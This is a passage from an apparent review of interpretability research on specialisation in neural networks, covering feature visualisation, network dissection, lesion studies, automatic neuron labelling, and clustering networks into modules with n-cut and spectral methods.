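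One theory holds that brains specialise because keeping most neurons quiet saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation, because language models specialise as human brains do even though their training doesn't penalise the number of active units. They suggest that separate units prevent different computations from interfering with each other. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the amount of interference.

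They also compare the match to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals such as bats and whales arrive at the same trait. That comparison requires the two systems to be independent, but language models learn from text that people wrote. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, so assigning them to human brain networks is partly a hypothesis. There is good causal evidence for specialisation inside the models, but no common cause has yet been tested for its resemblance to the brain.

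## Observing which edges, shapes and objects units respond to

A localiser starts from a chosen contrast between inputs, but researchers who study image classifiers have more often started with a single unit and tried to find out what makes it fire. They can search real images for the ones that excite it most, synthesise an image that excites it, or measure how well the image regions where it is active overlap with labelled objects. These are all upstream measures, so none shows by itself what the unit contributes to the network's answer. Most of the detailed results come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015, which are tiny by current standards.

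### The images that excite a unit most

To find a unit's top images, a researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and looks at the ten or twenty photographs with the highest activations. For a convolutional unit, she reduces each photograph's map of activations to one number, such as the average or the peak, before ranking the photographs. She can enlarge the map to the size of the photograph to see where the unit is active. If the top twenty photographs all contain wheels and the unit is active on the wheels, a reasonable first guess is that it detects wheels.

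Weaker responses also help show what a unit detects. *Zoom In* reports that images that moderately excite a curve detector generally show imperfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle. We would expect this if the unit measures how closely the image matches a particular curve.

The main weakness of top images is that things in photographs occur together. Dogs' heads come with fur, and often with grass and a collar, so units that detect any one of these could have much the same top images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses this by pairing each top image with one of similar content that barely activates the unit. A good label then has to describe something in the top image that is missing from the other. Most labelling methods still take their candidate labels from the top images alone.

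### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Another way to avoid these coincidences is to build the image from scratch, which researchers call feature visualisation. They start from random noise, calculate how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for each step as

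$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The advantage over photographs is that the method adds things to the picture only because they raise the activation.

Plain gradient ascent, though, tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but contains no recognisable object or pattern (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). Researchers therefore constrain the image. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. Or they can restrict the search to images that a separate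 generative model rates as realistic. This last option gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

A single synthesised image can also mislead, because it usually shows only one of the things that excite the unit. For one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, the image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then synthesised several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and fur was the common element. The photographs that most excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Hod and colleagues apply the same technique to whole clusters of units.

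### Network dissection

With both methods, a person has to decide what a set of images has in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score. They combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for more than a thousand concepts. The labels cover colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes, and most of them apply to individual pixels.

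For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It enlarges the unit's response maps to the size of the images and marks every pixel above that level as active. It then compares the active region with the pixels that carry a given label, using the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

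where $M_k(x)$ is the active region of unit $k$ in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels in total, so the unit is active on 5,000. If 8,000 pixels are labeled "wheel" and the unit is active on 2,000 of them, the union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels and the IoU is 2,000 / 11,000, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues compare every unit with every concept, label each unit with the concept that scores highest, and count the unit as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

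This cut-off sounds very low, partly because the score falls with any difference in size between the unit's active area and the labelled area. If "car" covered 50,000 pixels, a unit active on 5,000 couldn't score above 0.10 even if every active pixel fell on a car. A unit with a low score can still be informative: in later work by some of the same researchers, a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" distinguished aircraft from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass 0.04 even in ResNet, the network that did best on this test. Network dissection therefore gives a unit the best-matching label available, which may not match closely.

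The labels also depend on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues asked people whether labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. For units that people had found interpretable, they approved 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 37% in its first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect. A missing word can also produce a misleading label. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mentions a unit that correlates best with "cat" but appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

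Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right things to label. They replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that preserves the layer's information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did, which is good evidence that training aligns concepts with single units more than chance would. *Feature Visualization* adds that random mixtures often seem interpretable too, though less often than single units.

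The task also affects what the units detect. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white images, and so never saw a colour image as input, had almost no colour detectors.

### From edges to cars

Network dissection finds mostly colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and parts in the last ones. To describe the early layers in more detail, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1 into families by hand. They used images synthesised to activate each unit, the photographs that activated it most, and the weights between layers.

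| Layer | Typical units |
|---|---|
| First | Edges at a particular angle (Gabor filters), contrasts between colours |
| Second | Edges at a particular angle, regardless of exact position or which side is darker |
| Third | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners |
| Fourth | Small circles, triangles, eyes, black and white as opposed to colour |
| Fifth | Larger curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, fur, crude heads |

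The researchers describe many of these families as categories of convenience. By the fifth layer, many units are hard to describe simply, such as those that respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things.

The curve detectors in the fifth layer have the best evidence behind them, because *Zoom In* tests them in several ways besides looking at top images. The researchers drew artificial curves and found that each unit fired only near its preferred angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle began to fire. They could also see from the weights how the units detect curves, since each one receives positive weights from smaller curve detectors arranged along its own curve. Finally, they set all the weights by hand to detect curves the same way, and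 the resulting units behaved much like the originals. A curve detector might still occasionally fire on something else, but these tests make it unlikely that it responds to curves only as a side effect of detecting something else.

The same approach shows how the network's middle-layer car detector combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels. A convolutional unit has a separate weight for each position in the small area it takes input from, so the weights also show where each part should be. Windows excite the car detector when they are near the top of the area, and wheels when they are near the bottom.

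In the next layer, however, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of having a dedicated car detector. This is an example of superposition. It causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. But someone sorting units by their top images might file these units under "dog" and overlook their role in recognising cars.

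### Branch specialisation

The order of units in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But some networks have branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that similar units often end up in the same branch.

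The earliest example is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012. To train it efficiently on two graphics processors, they split its first two layers into halves that only rejoin after the second layer. After training, the first layer of one half contained black-and-white edge detectors, and the first layer of the other contained detectors for broad patches of colour. Nobody designed this division, and it appears again when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other networks in two, or train on pictures of places instead of objects. AlexNet's later layers seem to contain dozens of small clusters of related units, but the researchers couldn't be confident that these weren't noise.

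InceptionV1 provides clearer examples in later layers. Most of its layers have four branches, and the smallest branch uses filters that cover five by five positions. In the fourth layer, this branch has 32 of the 256 units, including all nine that distinguish black and white from colour. In the fifth layer, it has 96 of the 480 units, including all 30 related to curves. If units were distributed among the branches at random, the probability of the first result would be less than 1 in $10^8$, and that of the second less than 1 in $10^{20}$.

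These probabilities likely overstate the evidence. Curve detectors at different angles build on similar inputs, so we wouldn't expect training to place each one independently even if branches had no general tendency to specialise. Filter size could also explain the result, since larger filters might suit curves better. Voss and colleagues answer that the fourth and fifth layers contain fairly similar features at the same scale, but the branch with the large filters specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the other. Filter size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

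Their intuition, which they didn't test, is that specialisation comes from a feedback loop. If the first part of a branch happens to contain several curve fragments, units later in the branch can easily combine them into curves, and training then favours more curve fragments in the first part.

They did test whether the groups exist only because of the branches. They took networks whose first two convolutional layers have no branches and collected the weights between those layers in a matrix $W$, with one row for each unit in the first layer and one column for each unit in the second. They ignored the signs of the weights, because they wanted to know which units connect strongly, whether or not one excites the other. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into a sum of simpler patterns:

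$$|W| = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $u_r$ gives every first-layer unit a score, and each $v_r$ does the same for the second layer. Units with similar scores tend to connect to similar units, and the earlier patterns account for more of the variation. In a version of InceptionV1, the first pattern separated colour from black and white, as AlexNet's two halves do. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The results were similar for networks trained on objects and on places.

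This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by fineness of detail. The researchers built a small network with four branches, which specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, medium colour patterns, and coarse colour patterns.

So in this case, grouping units by their wiring gives the same groups as grouping them by their responses to inputs, which wasn't guaranteed. However, the evidence for unbranched networks covers only the two layers nearest the image. It shows the main way connections vary, and units could vary in this way without forming separate groups with few links between them. The researchers also didn't lesion a branch to see which classes depended on it. In a commentary on the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes point out that many of their colleagues would expect each specialised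 area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. In these networks, similar specialisation appears without any rule specific to a branch.

### Removing the units that matter to a class

A unit can respond to snow without the network using that unit to recognise snowy scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by combining network dissection with lesions. They used a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

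The network's last convolutional layer has 512 units, which together matched 93 concepts at the same cut-off of 0.04: 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit receives only one concept label, so at least 93 units matched a concept, and the true number is higher because several units often matched the same one. The training labels named scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", not the objects in them, so the network developed its aeroplane detector without being trained on the label "airplane".

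The researchers then switched off units one at a time and measured how well the network could still distinguish one scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose the most important units using training images, then measured the effect of removing those units on new images.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resort against all other scenes | Accuracy across all 365 scenes |
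|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, but removing the other 492 lowered it by only about 3.6 points. The network therefore relies mostly on a small number of units to recognise any one scene.

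These units also help the network recognize other scenes, so they aren't a module for ski resorts alone. The test set has 100 images of each scene, or 36,500 in total, so the fall from 53.3% to 52.6% after the lesion represents about 250 images. At most 100 of those can be ski resorts, and the rest must be other scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scenes matched concepts more closely than units important to one scene or none. The units that are easiest to describe by their input tend to be shared, like the wheel detector used for both cars and bicycles.

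The lesions also don't show that a unit matters because of the concept in its label. The snow unit might help the network to recognise ski resorts through something else that excites it. A better test is to choose units by their label and check whether removing them has the effect you'd expect from that label. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched "tree", the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

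### Logical descriptions of units

Network dissection describes each unit with a single concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) also allows combinations of concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten that overlap most with the unit's active region. It then tries adding another concept to each, keeps the ten best descriptions, and repeats. One unit in a small ResNet had an IoU of 0.14 with "water", 0.15 with "water OR river" and 0.16 with "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

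Sometimes the longer description changes what the unit appears to detect. Network dissection labels another unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises this to 0.17 and includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, except football fields. Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The average could not have fallen, because the search can always keep the best single concept. An average below 0.1 also leaves much of the units' behaviour unexplained.

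Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% of the units were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Telling the two apart takes human judgement, since a unit can look polysemantic merely because Broden has no label for what its concepts have in common. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.

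A unit that is easy to describe isn't necessarily useful. Mu and Andreas found that the image network tended to be more accurate on images that activated its better-described units (a correlation of 0.31). They found the opposite (−0.60) in a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some of that network's best-described units had learned crude shortcuts, such as favouring "contradiction" when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second doesn't. The method is also hard to apply widely because, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, it needs images with labelled regions and mainly suits convolutional units.

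### How reliable automatic labels are

Researchers have since moved towards using models that take in images and write labels in ordinary language, so the labels no longer have to come from a fixed list. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes this trend and extends it to neurons in monkeys. A fluent label can still be wrong, so it needs to be tested. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that a good input-based label should distinguish the inputs that strongly activate a unit from those that don't. It doesn't cover labels based on a unit's effect on the output, which are less common.

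The result of such a test depends heavily on the images it uses. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 is given the 20 images that activate a unit most and must pick the next five from a set of ten. The researchers conclude that its choices predict what the unit responds to. However, the other five images come from the half of the dataset that activates the unit least. For a unit that responds to spaniels, a model that had only identified "animal" as the common feature could probably still pick the right five.

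*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a much harder test. A model has to use a unit's label to predict how strongly the unit responds to five of the 20 images that activate it most. The score rises as the predictions approach the real activations, and a perfect match would presumably score 1. The average scores for the three types of unit were between 0.148 and 0.194, even though the researchers had selected high-confidence units. The labels seem to capture roughly what a unit responds to, but little of why it responds more to one suitable image than another.

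A label may also change with the images that the researcher uses. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures this by resampling the images many times and labelling the unit again each time. It then gives each unit a set of possible concepts instead of a single label, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the true one. The set conveys uncertainty better than a single label does, but the method assumes that each unit has one true concept, which isn't the case for a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

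Polysemantic units are also a problem for the newest labelling methods. *LINE* (2026) proposes labels for a unit, tests them on generated images and uses the results to improve its next proposals. Its developers acknowledge that for a polysemantic unit, the search may raise its score by focusing on just one of the unit's meanings. The resulting label could pass a test on images that match that meaning and still miss most of what the unit responds to.

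## Clustering neurons from weights and activations, then removing the clusters

Labelling units one at a time doesn't show which of them work together. Researchers can also divide the whole network into groups automatically, using only its weights or the correlations between its units, and then test whether the groups do anything distinctive. This way, they don't have to decide in advance what the groups should be for. But a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the network has no real ones, so the results mean little without comparing them with chance.

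Two papers by overlapping teams provide most of the evidence. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues tested whether trained networks divide into structural modules. Hod and colleagues then tested whether the resulting groups have distinct functions.

### From a network to a graph

Every unit in a fully connected network becomes a node in a graph, including the input pixels and the logits. Two units in neighbouring layers have a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Weights of −0.8 and 0.8 make equally strong links, because a unit that suppresses another affects it as much as one that excites it. The graph leaves out the biases.

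In a convolutional network, each channel is a node. A small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the strength of the link is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Filan and colleagues leave the input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

Hod and colleagues build a second graph from activations. They run a set of images through the network and compute the Spearman correlation between every two units, which is high if both units rank the images in nearly the same order. They square it, so two units with exactly opposite rankings have as strong a link as two with the same ranking. They use each unit's value before the ReLU, because the ReLU outputs zero for every inactive unit, however far it was from activating. This graph can link units in distant layers, whereas the weight graph links only units in neighbouring layers.

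The activation graph is an upstream measure because it depends on how neurons respond to images. The weight graph needs no images, so if its groups respond to related inputs, that is a finding about the network and not a consequence of how the researchers chose the groups.

### The normalised cut

A good division puts strong links inside groups and leaves weak ones between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a division falls short of this:

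$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths of each unit in the group, so a link between two members counts twice.

Suppose a graph has two groups, each with internal links of total strength 10, and the links between them have total strength 2. Each group has a volume of 10 + 10 + 2 = 22, and the n-cut is 2/22 + 2/22, or about 0.18. Dividing by the volume stops the algorithm from cutting off one weakly connected unit, because each link leaving a group adds more to the n-cut when the group's volume is small.

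Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives a more intuitive number. If you pick a group at random, and then pick one of the link-ends attached to its units with probability proportional to its strength, n-cut$/k$ is the probability that the link leaves the group. In the example this is 9%. With 12 equal groups and evenly spread links, it would be about 11 in 12, for an n-cut of about 11. (Hod and colleagues halve the sum in their definition, which makes no difference to comparisons.)

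### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest possible n-cut is computationally infeasible for a graph of this size, so both teams use an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from a matrix called the Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ contains the strengths of all the links and $D$ has each unit's total link strength on its diagonal. If we assign a number $u_i$ to every unit, then

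$$u^{\top} L u = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

This sum is small if strongly linked units have similar numbers. The algorithm finds $k$ different sets of numbers that keep it small relative to the units' total link strengths, namely the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}L$ with the lowest eigenvalues. If the network consisted of $k$ disconnected parts, the lowest $k$ eigenvalues would all be zero, and the eigenvectors could be chosen to be constant within each part. Trained networks don't separate this cleanly, but units in the same well-connected group still tend to get similar numbers.

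The algorithm treats each unit's $k$ numbers as coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space, then groups nearby points using a standard method called k-means. This method places $k$ centres, then alternates between assigning each unit to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average position of its units, until the groups stop changing. The result depends somewhat on where the centres start, and it may not be the division with the lowest n-cut.

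### Trained networks against their own shuffles

A network might have a low n-cut only because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest, which would give some groups of neurons strong internal links however the weights were arranged. To check for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of each trained network, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. They call a network "relatively clusterable" if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled versions, and "absolutely clusterable" if its n-cut is simply low.

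Comparing trained networks with untrained or shuffled ones was new. In 2018 Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino had proposed a different method, which grouped the units of a trained network by similar patterns of connection, and their later work related modularity to performance on new data. But Filan and colleagues point out that this earlier work didn't include such comparisons.

They began with fully connected networks of four hidden layers with 256 units each, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, they trained each network further while pruning it, gradually setting the smallest weights to zero until 90% of the weights were zero. They chose pruning because Clune and colleagues had suggested that pressure for fewer connections might produce modularity in biology. They set $k$ to 12 and trained five networks in each condition.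 Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4.

| Training on MNIST | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Ordinary, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Weight decay, then pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
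| Penalty on absolute weights, then pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cuts of the trained networks, but it lowered those of their shuffles almost as much, so most of its effect comes from having fewer connections. Dropout increased the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, which they measured with a version of the score Q. The two kinds of weight penalty had irregular effects. Some networks trained with weight decay had n-cuts near zero because a few small groups had almost no links to the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because such a score gives little information about how most of the network is organised.

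The differences are statistically clear but modest. In the best case in the table, an n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of the connection strength leaves its group, compared with 77% for the shuffles. So these networks have more structure than expected by chance, but they are far from meeting the textbook definition of a structural module.

The results were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups. With two groups, none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. If these networks contain structural modules, they apparently don't divide the network into two halves.

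### Structure appears with learning

The extra clusterability could be a side effect of thousands of small adjustments to the weights, regardless of what the network learned. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn. The networks' n-cuts before pruning stayed at about their starting level, even after 1,000 passes through the data, and after pruning they were no lower than those of the shuffles.

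They then used only 3,000 noise images, few enough for a network to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the random labels, and each became more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Clusterability therefore came with learning, even though memorising random labels involves no meaningful subtasks such as "find the wheels". These networks were about as clusterable as those that learned to read digits.

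Both the pattern of connections that survive pruning and the strengths of those connections contribute to the structure. When the researchers shuffled the remaining weights among the surviving connections, the n-cuts were higher than in the trained networks but lower than in ordinary shuffles.

### Tasks that ought to divide

If clusters come from separate computations, a task with separable parts should produce more clusters. Filan and colleagues built such a task by placing two digits side by side, each squeezed to half its width. In the "halves-diff" version, the digits are independent and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could use some units for the left digit and others for the right, then combine the results. In the "halves-same" version, both digits belong to the same class, which is also the answer, so there is less reason to process them separately. They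 also made both versions with images of clothes, adding the class numbers in "halves-diff".

| Pruned networks | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, halves-diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Digits, halves-same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| Clothes, halves-diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |
| Clothes, halves-same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |

The result for digits matches the hypothesis. For clothes, the gap is only slightly larger in the divisible task, and the n-cut is higher. The divisible tasks are also much harder, so the two versions differ in more than whether the work can be split. Pruned networks reached 94% on the digit sums but 99.5% when both digits were the same.

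A low n-cut also doesn't show that the clusters separate left from right, so Hod and colleagues checked this with a method from Watanabe. For every first-layer unit in networks trained on digit sums, they computed the correlation between the unit's activity and the brightness of each pixel across the test images. This gives a map of where in the image the unit is sensitive. They flipped the signs of some maps so that opposite units wouldn't cancel out, then averaged the maps within each cluster. Almost every cluster was mostly sensitive to one half of the image, and much more so than random groups of the same size. This held for clusters from both weights and activations. It is probably the clearest case of clustering recovering a division that the researchers had reason to expect.

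Two other tests suggest limits. For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side. The divisible version gave somewhat lower n-cuts, but none of the pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. In the other test, they mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, and the network had to count the lines. If different regions of a network specialised in different kinds of input, training on the mixture should give lower n-cuts than training on either dataset alone, but it gave values in between.

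### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST were usually no more clusterable than their shuffles, except with weight decay before pruning. Filan and colleagues then trained 50 larger VGG-type networks, five in each of ten training conditions, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "truck". Only 10 had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, and nine of those were pruned networks trained with dropout, with or without weight decay.

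In several of the other conditions, the shuffles had much *lower* n-cuts than the trained networks. For example, networks with ordinary training averaged 8.19, while their shuffles averaged 3.82. Tiny isolated groups might be the problem again, this time in the shuffles. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about how the trained networks are organised. Still, these results don't support the claim that training generally makes convolutional networks clusterable.

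The ImageNet results are more favourable. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Filan and colleagues took six networks that others had trained on it and compared each with 100 shuffles.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
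| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Every network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the weights isn't random, but it doesn't show that the networks are strongly modular. The n-cuts of ResNet-34's shuffles have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so a difference of under 1% puts the trained network below all of them. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut mostly because its designers built it with parallel branches, which the shuffles keep.

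### Measuring what the clusters do

The n-cut describes only wiring, so these results don't show whether a cluster has its own function. Hod and colleagues developed four automatic ways to measure this.

They divided networks into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks, using either the weight graph or the activation graph. They clustered either the whole network at once or each layer with its neighbours. Clustering the whole network can produce clusters that span several layers, so they split these by layer and compared each piece with its own 19 random groups.

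Two measures come from lesions. One is importance, the drop in overall accuracy. For coherence by class label, they compute the drop $\Delta_i$ separately for each class $i$ and take the range:

$$\text{class range} = \max_i \Delta_i - \min_i \Delta_i$$

If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 points on trucks and doesn't change it on birds, the range is at least 30 points. If accuracy falls by five points on every class, the range is zero. The range depends only on the two most extreme classes, so it can be the same for a group that serves one class and a group that serves half of them.

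The other two measures use feature visualisation to synthesise an image that excites a whole group of units at once. The visualisation score is the sum of the units' absolute activations before the ReLU, so a strongly negative value counts as much as a strongly positive one. A high score suggests that the units respond to related features, since one image can drive them all.

For the last measure, Hod and colleagues give the synthesised image to the network and compute the entropy of its output probabilities, $H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Low entropy would suggest that the group is coherent by class label. This tests the group's contribution less directly than a lesion does, because the output also depends on everything else in the synthesised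 image and on how the rest of the network responds to it.

### Two summaries that can disagree

Each network yields many groups, so Hod and colleagues need a way of combining the comparisons. They rank each cluster against its 19 random groups and convert the rank to a percentile. If $r$ random groups do better than the cluster, its percentile is $(r + 0.5)/20$, so the best possible value is 0.025 and the worst is 0.975. The Fisher statistic averages the negative logarithms over the network's $n$ clusters:

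$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Clusters no different from random groups give a value of about 0.98, and higher values mean that low percentiles are more common than expected by chance.

The logarithm gives much more weight to very good ranks than to very bad ones. Take four clusters with percentiles 0.025, 0.075, 0.775 and 0.925. Their negative logarithms are 3.69, 2.59, 0.25 and 0.08, which average 1.65, well above chance. But the third cluster does worse than 15 of its 19 random groups and the fourth does worse than 18. (With only four clusters, a statistic this high would still occur by chance about one time in ten.)

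The researchers therefore also report an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over the clusters, where $x$ is a cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random groups. A cluster that matches the random mean gets 1. Suppose removing a random group lowers accuracy by two points on average, and removing the four clusters one at a time lowers it by 6, 4, 1 and 0.2 points. The clusters' values are 1.50, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.18, which average 0.92. By this measure the typical cluster is slightly less important than a random group, even though the Fisher statistic is high.

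A high Fisher statistic shows that the clustering found unusually many standout groups, whereas the effect measure describes the typical group. The effect measure is also biased downwards. If removing a random group has no effect half the time and lowers accuracy by four points the other half, then $\mu$ is 2, and a random group scores either 0 or 1.33, for an average of 0.67. An effect measure below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are worse than random ones.

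### Important and coherent, but not by class

The clearest pattern is in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The second column of the table below gives its Fisher statistics for clusters from the whole network's weights. For each measure, the last column counts the significant results across the five networks that Hod and colleagues tested with it, using four clustering methods on each. Because they ran many tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was at most 0.025.

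| Measure | Fisher statistic, VGG-16 (chance: 0.98) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: accuracy drop | 2.54 | 19 of 20 |
| Coherence by input: visualisation score | 1.72 | 15 of 20 |
| Coherence by label: class range | 0.49 | 2 of 20 |
| Coherence by label: output entropy | 1.19 | 4 of 20 |

So the clusters often matter to the network, and their units tend to respond to related inputs, but the clusters mostly don't serve particular classes. In VGG-16 the class range is well below chance. Removing a cluster usually does more damage than removing a random group, but spreads it more evenly over the classes. We would expect this from groups of units that detect features many classes share, like the wheel detector, although the test doesn't identify the features.

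For importance, the average effect was below 1 in 13 of the 20 cases, so the clustering found some unusually important groups, but the typical group was not one of them. VGG-16 is an exception, with an effect of 1.21 for the same clusters, which corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of a random group.

The effect on visualisation scores was more consistent but often small. For VGG-16's weight clusters it was 1.04, meaning scores about 9% above those of random groups. It was much larger for activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 network, which scored roughly twice as high as random groups. This is partly to be expected, because the clustering had already selected units whose activations rise and fall together (or in opposition), and one image should be able to drive such units strongly. The weight clusters are therefore better evidence, and they did about as well as the activation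 clusters in the ImageNet networks. None of the 15 significant results came from the small convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

Both significant results for class range came from weight clusters in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The statistic was 2.12 when the whole network was clustered at once and 1.27 when it was clustered layer by layer. The first result held when the researchers used 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. But the effect measures were only 0.41 and 0.69, so a minority of clusters seem to have been very class-specific while most were less so than random groups. This may be because a network of this size has more units than it needs for ten classes, so some can specialize in a single class, but Hod and colleagues didn't test this. In versions trained without dropout or weight decay, the statistic for the whole network fell to 1.13.

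The four significant results for entropy were all close to chance, between 1.12 and 1.23. Three came from the fully connected network trained on digits and one from the CIFAR-10 network.

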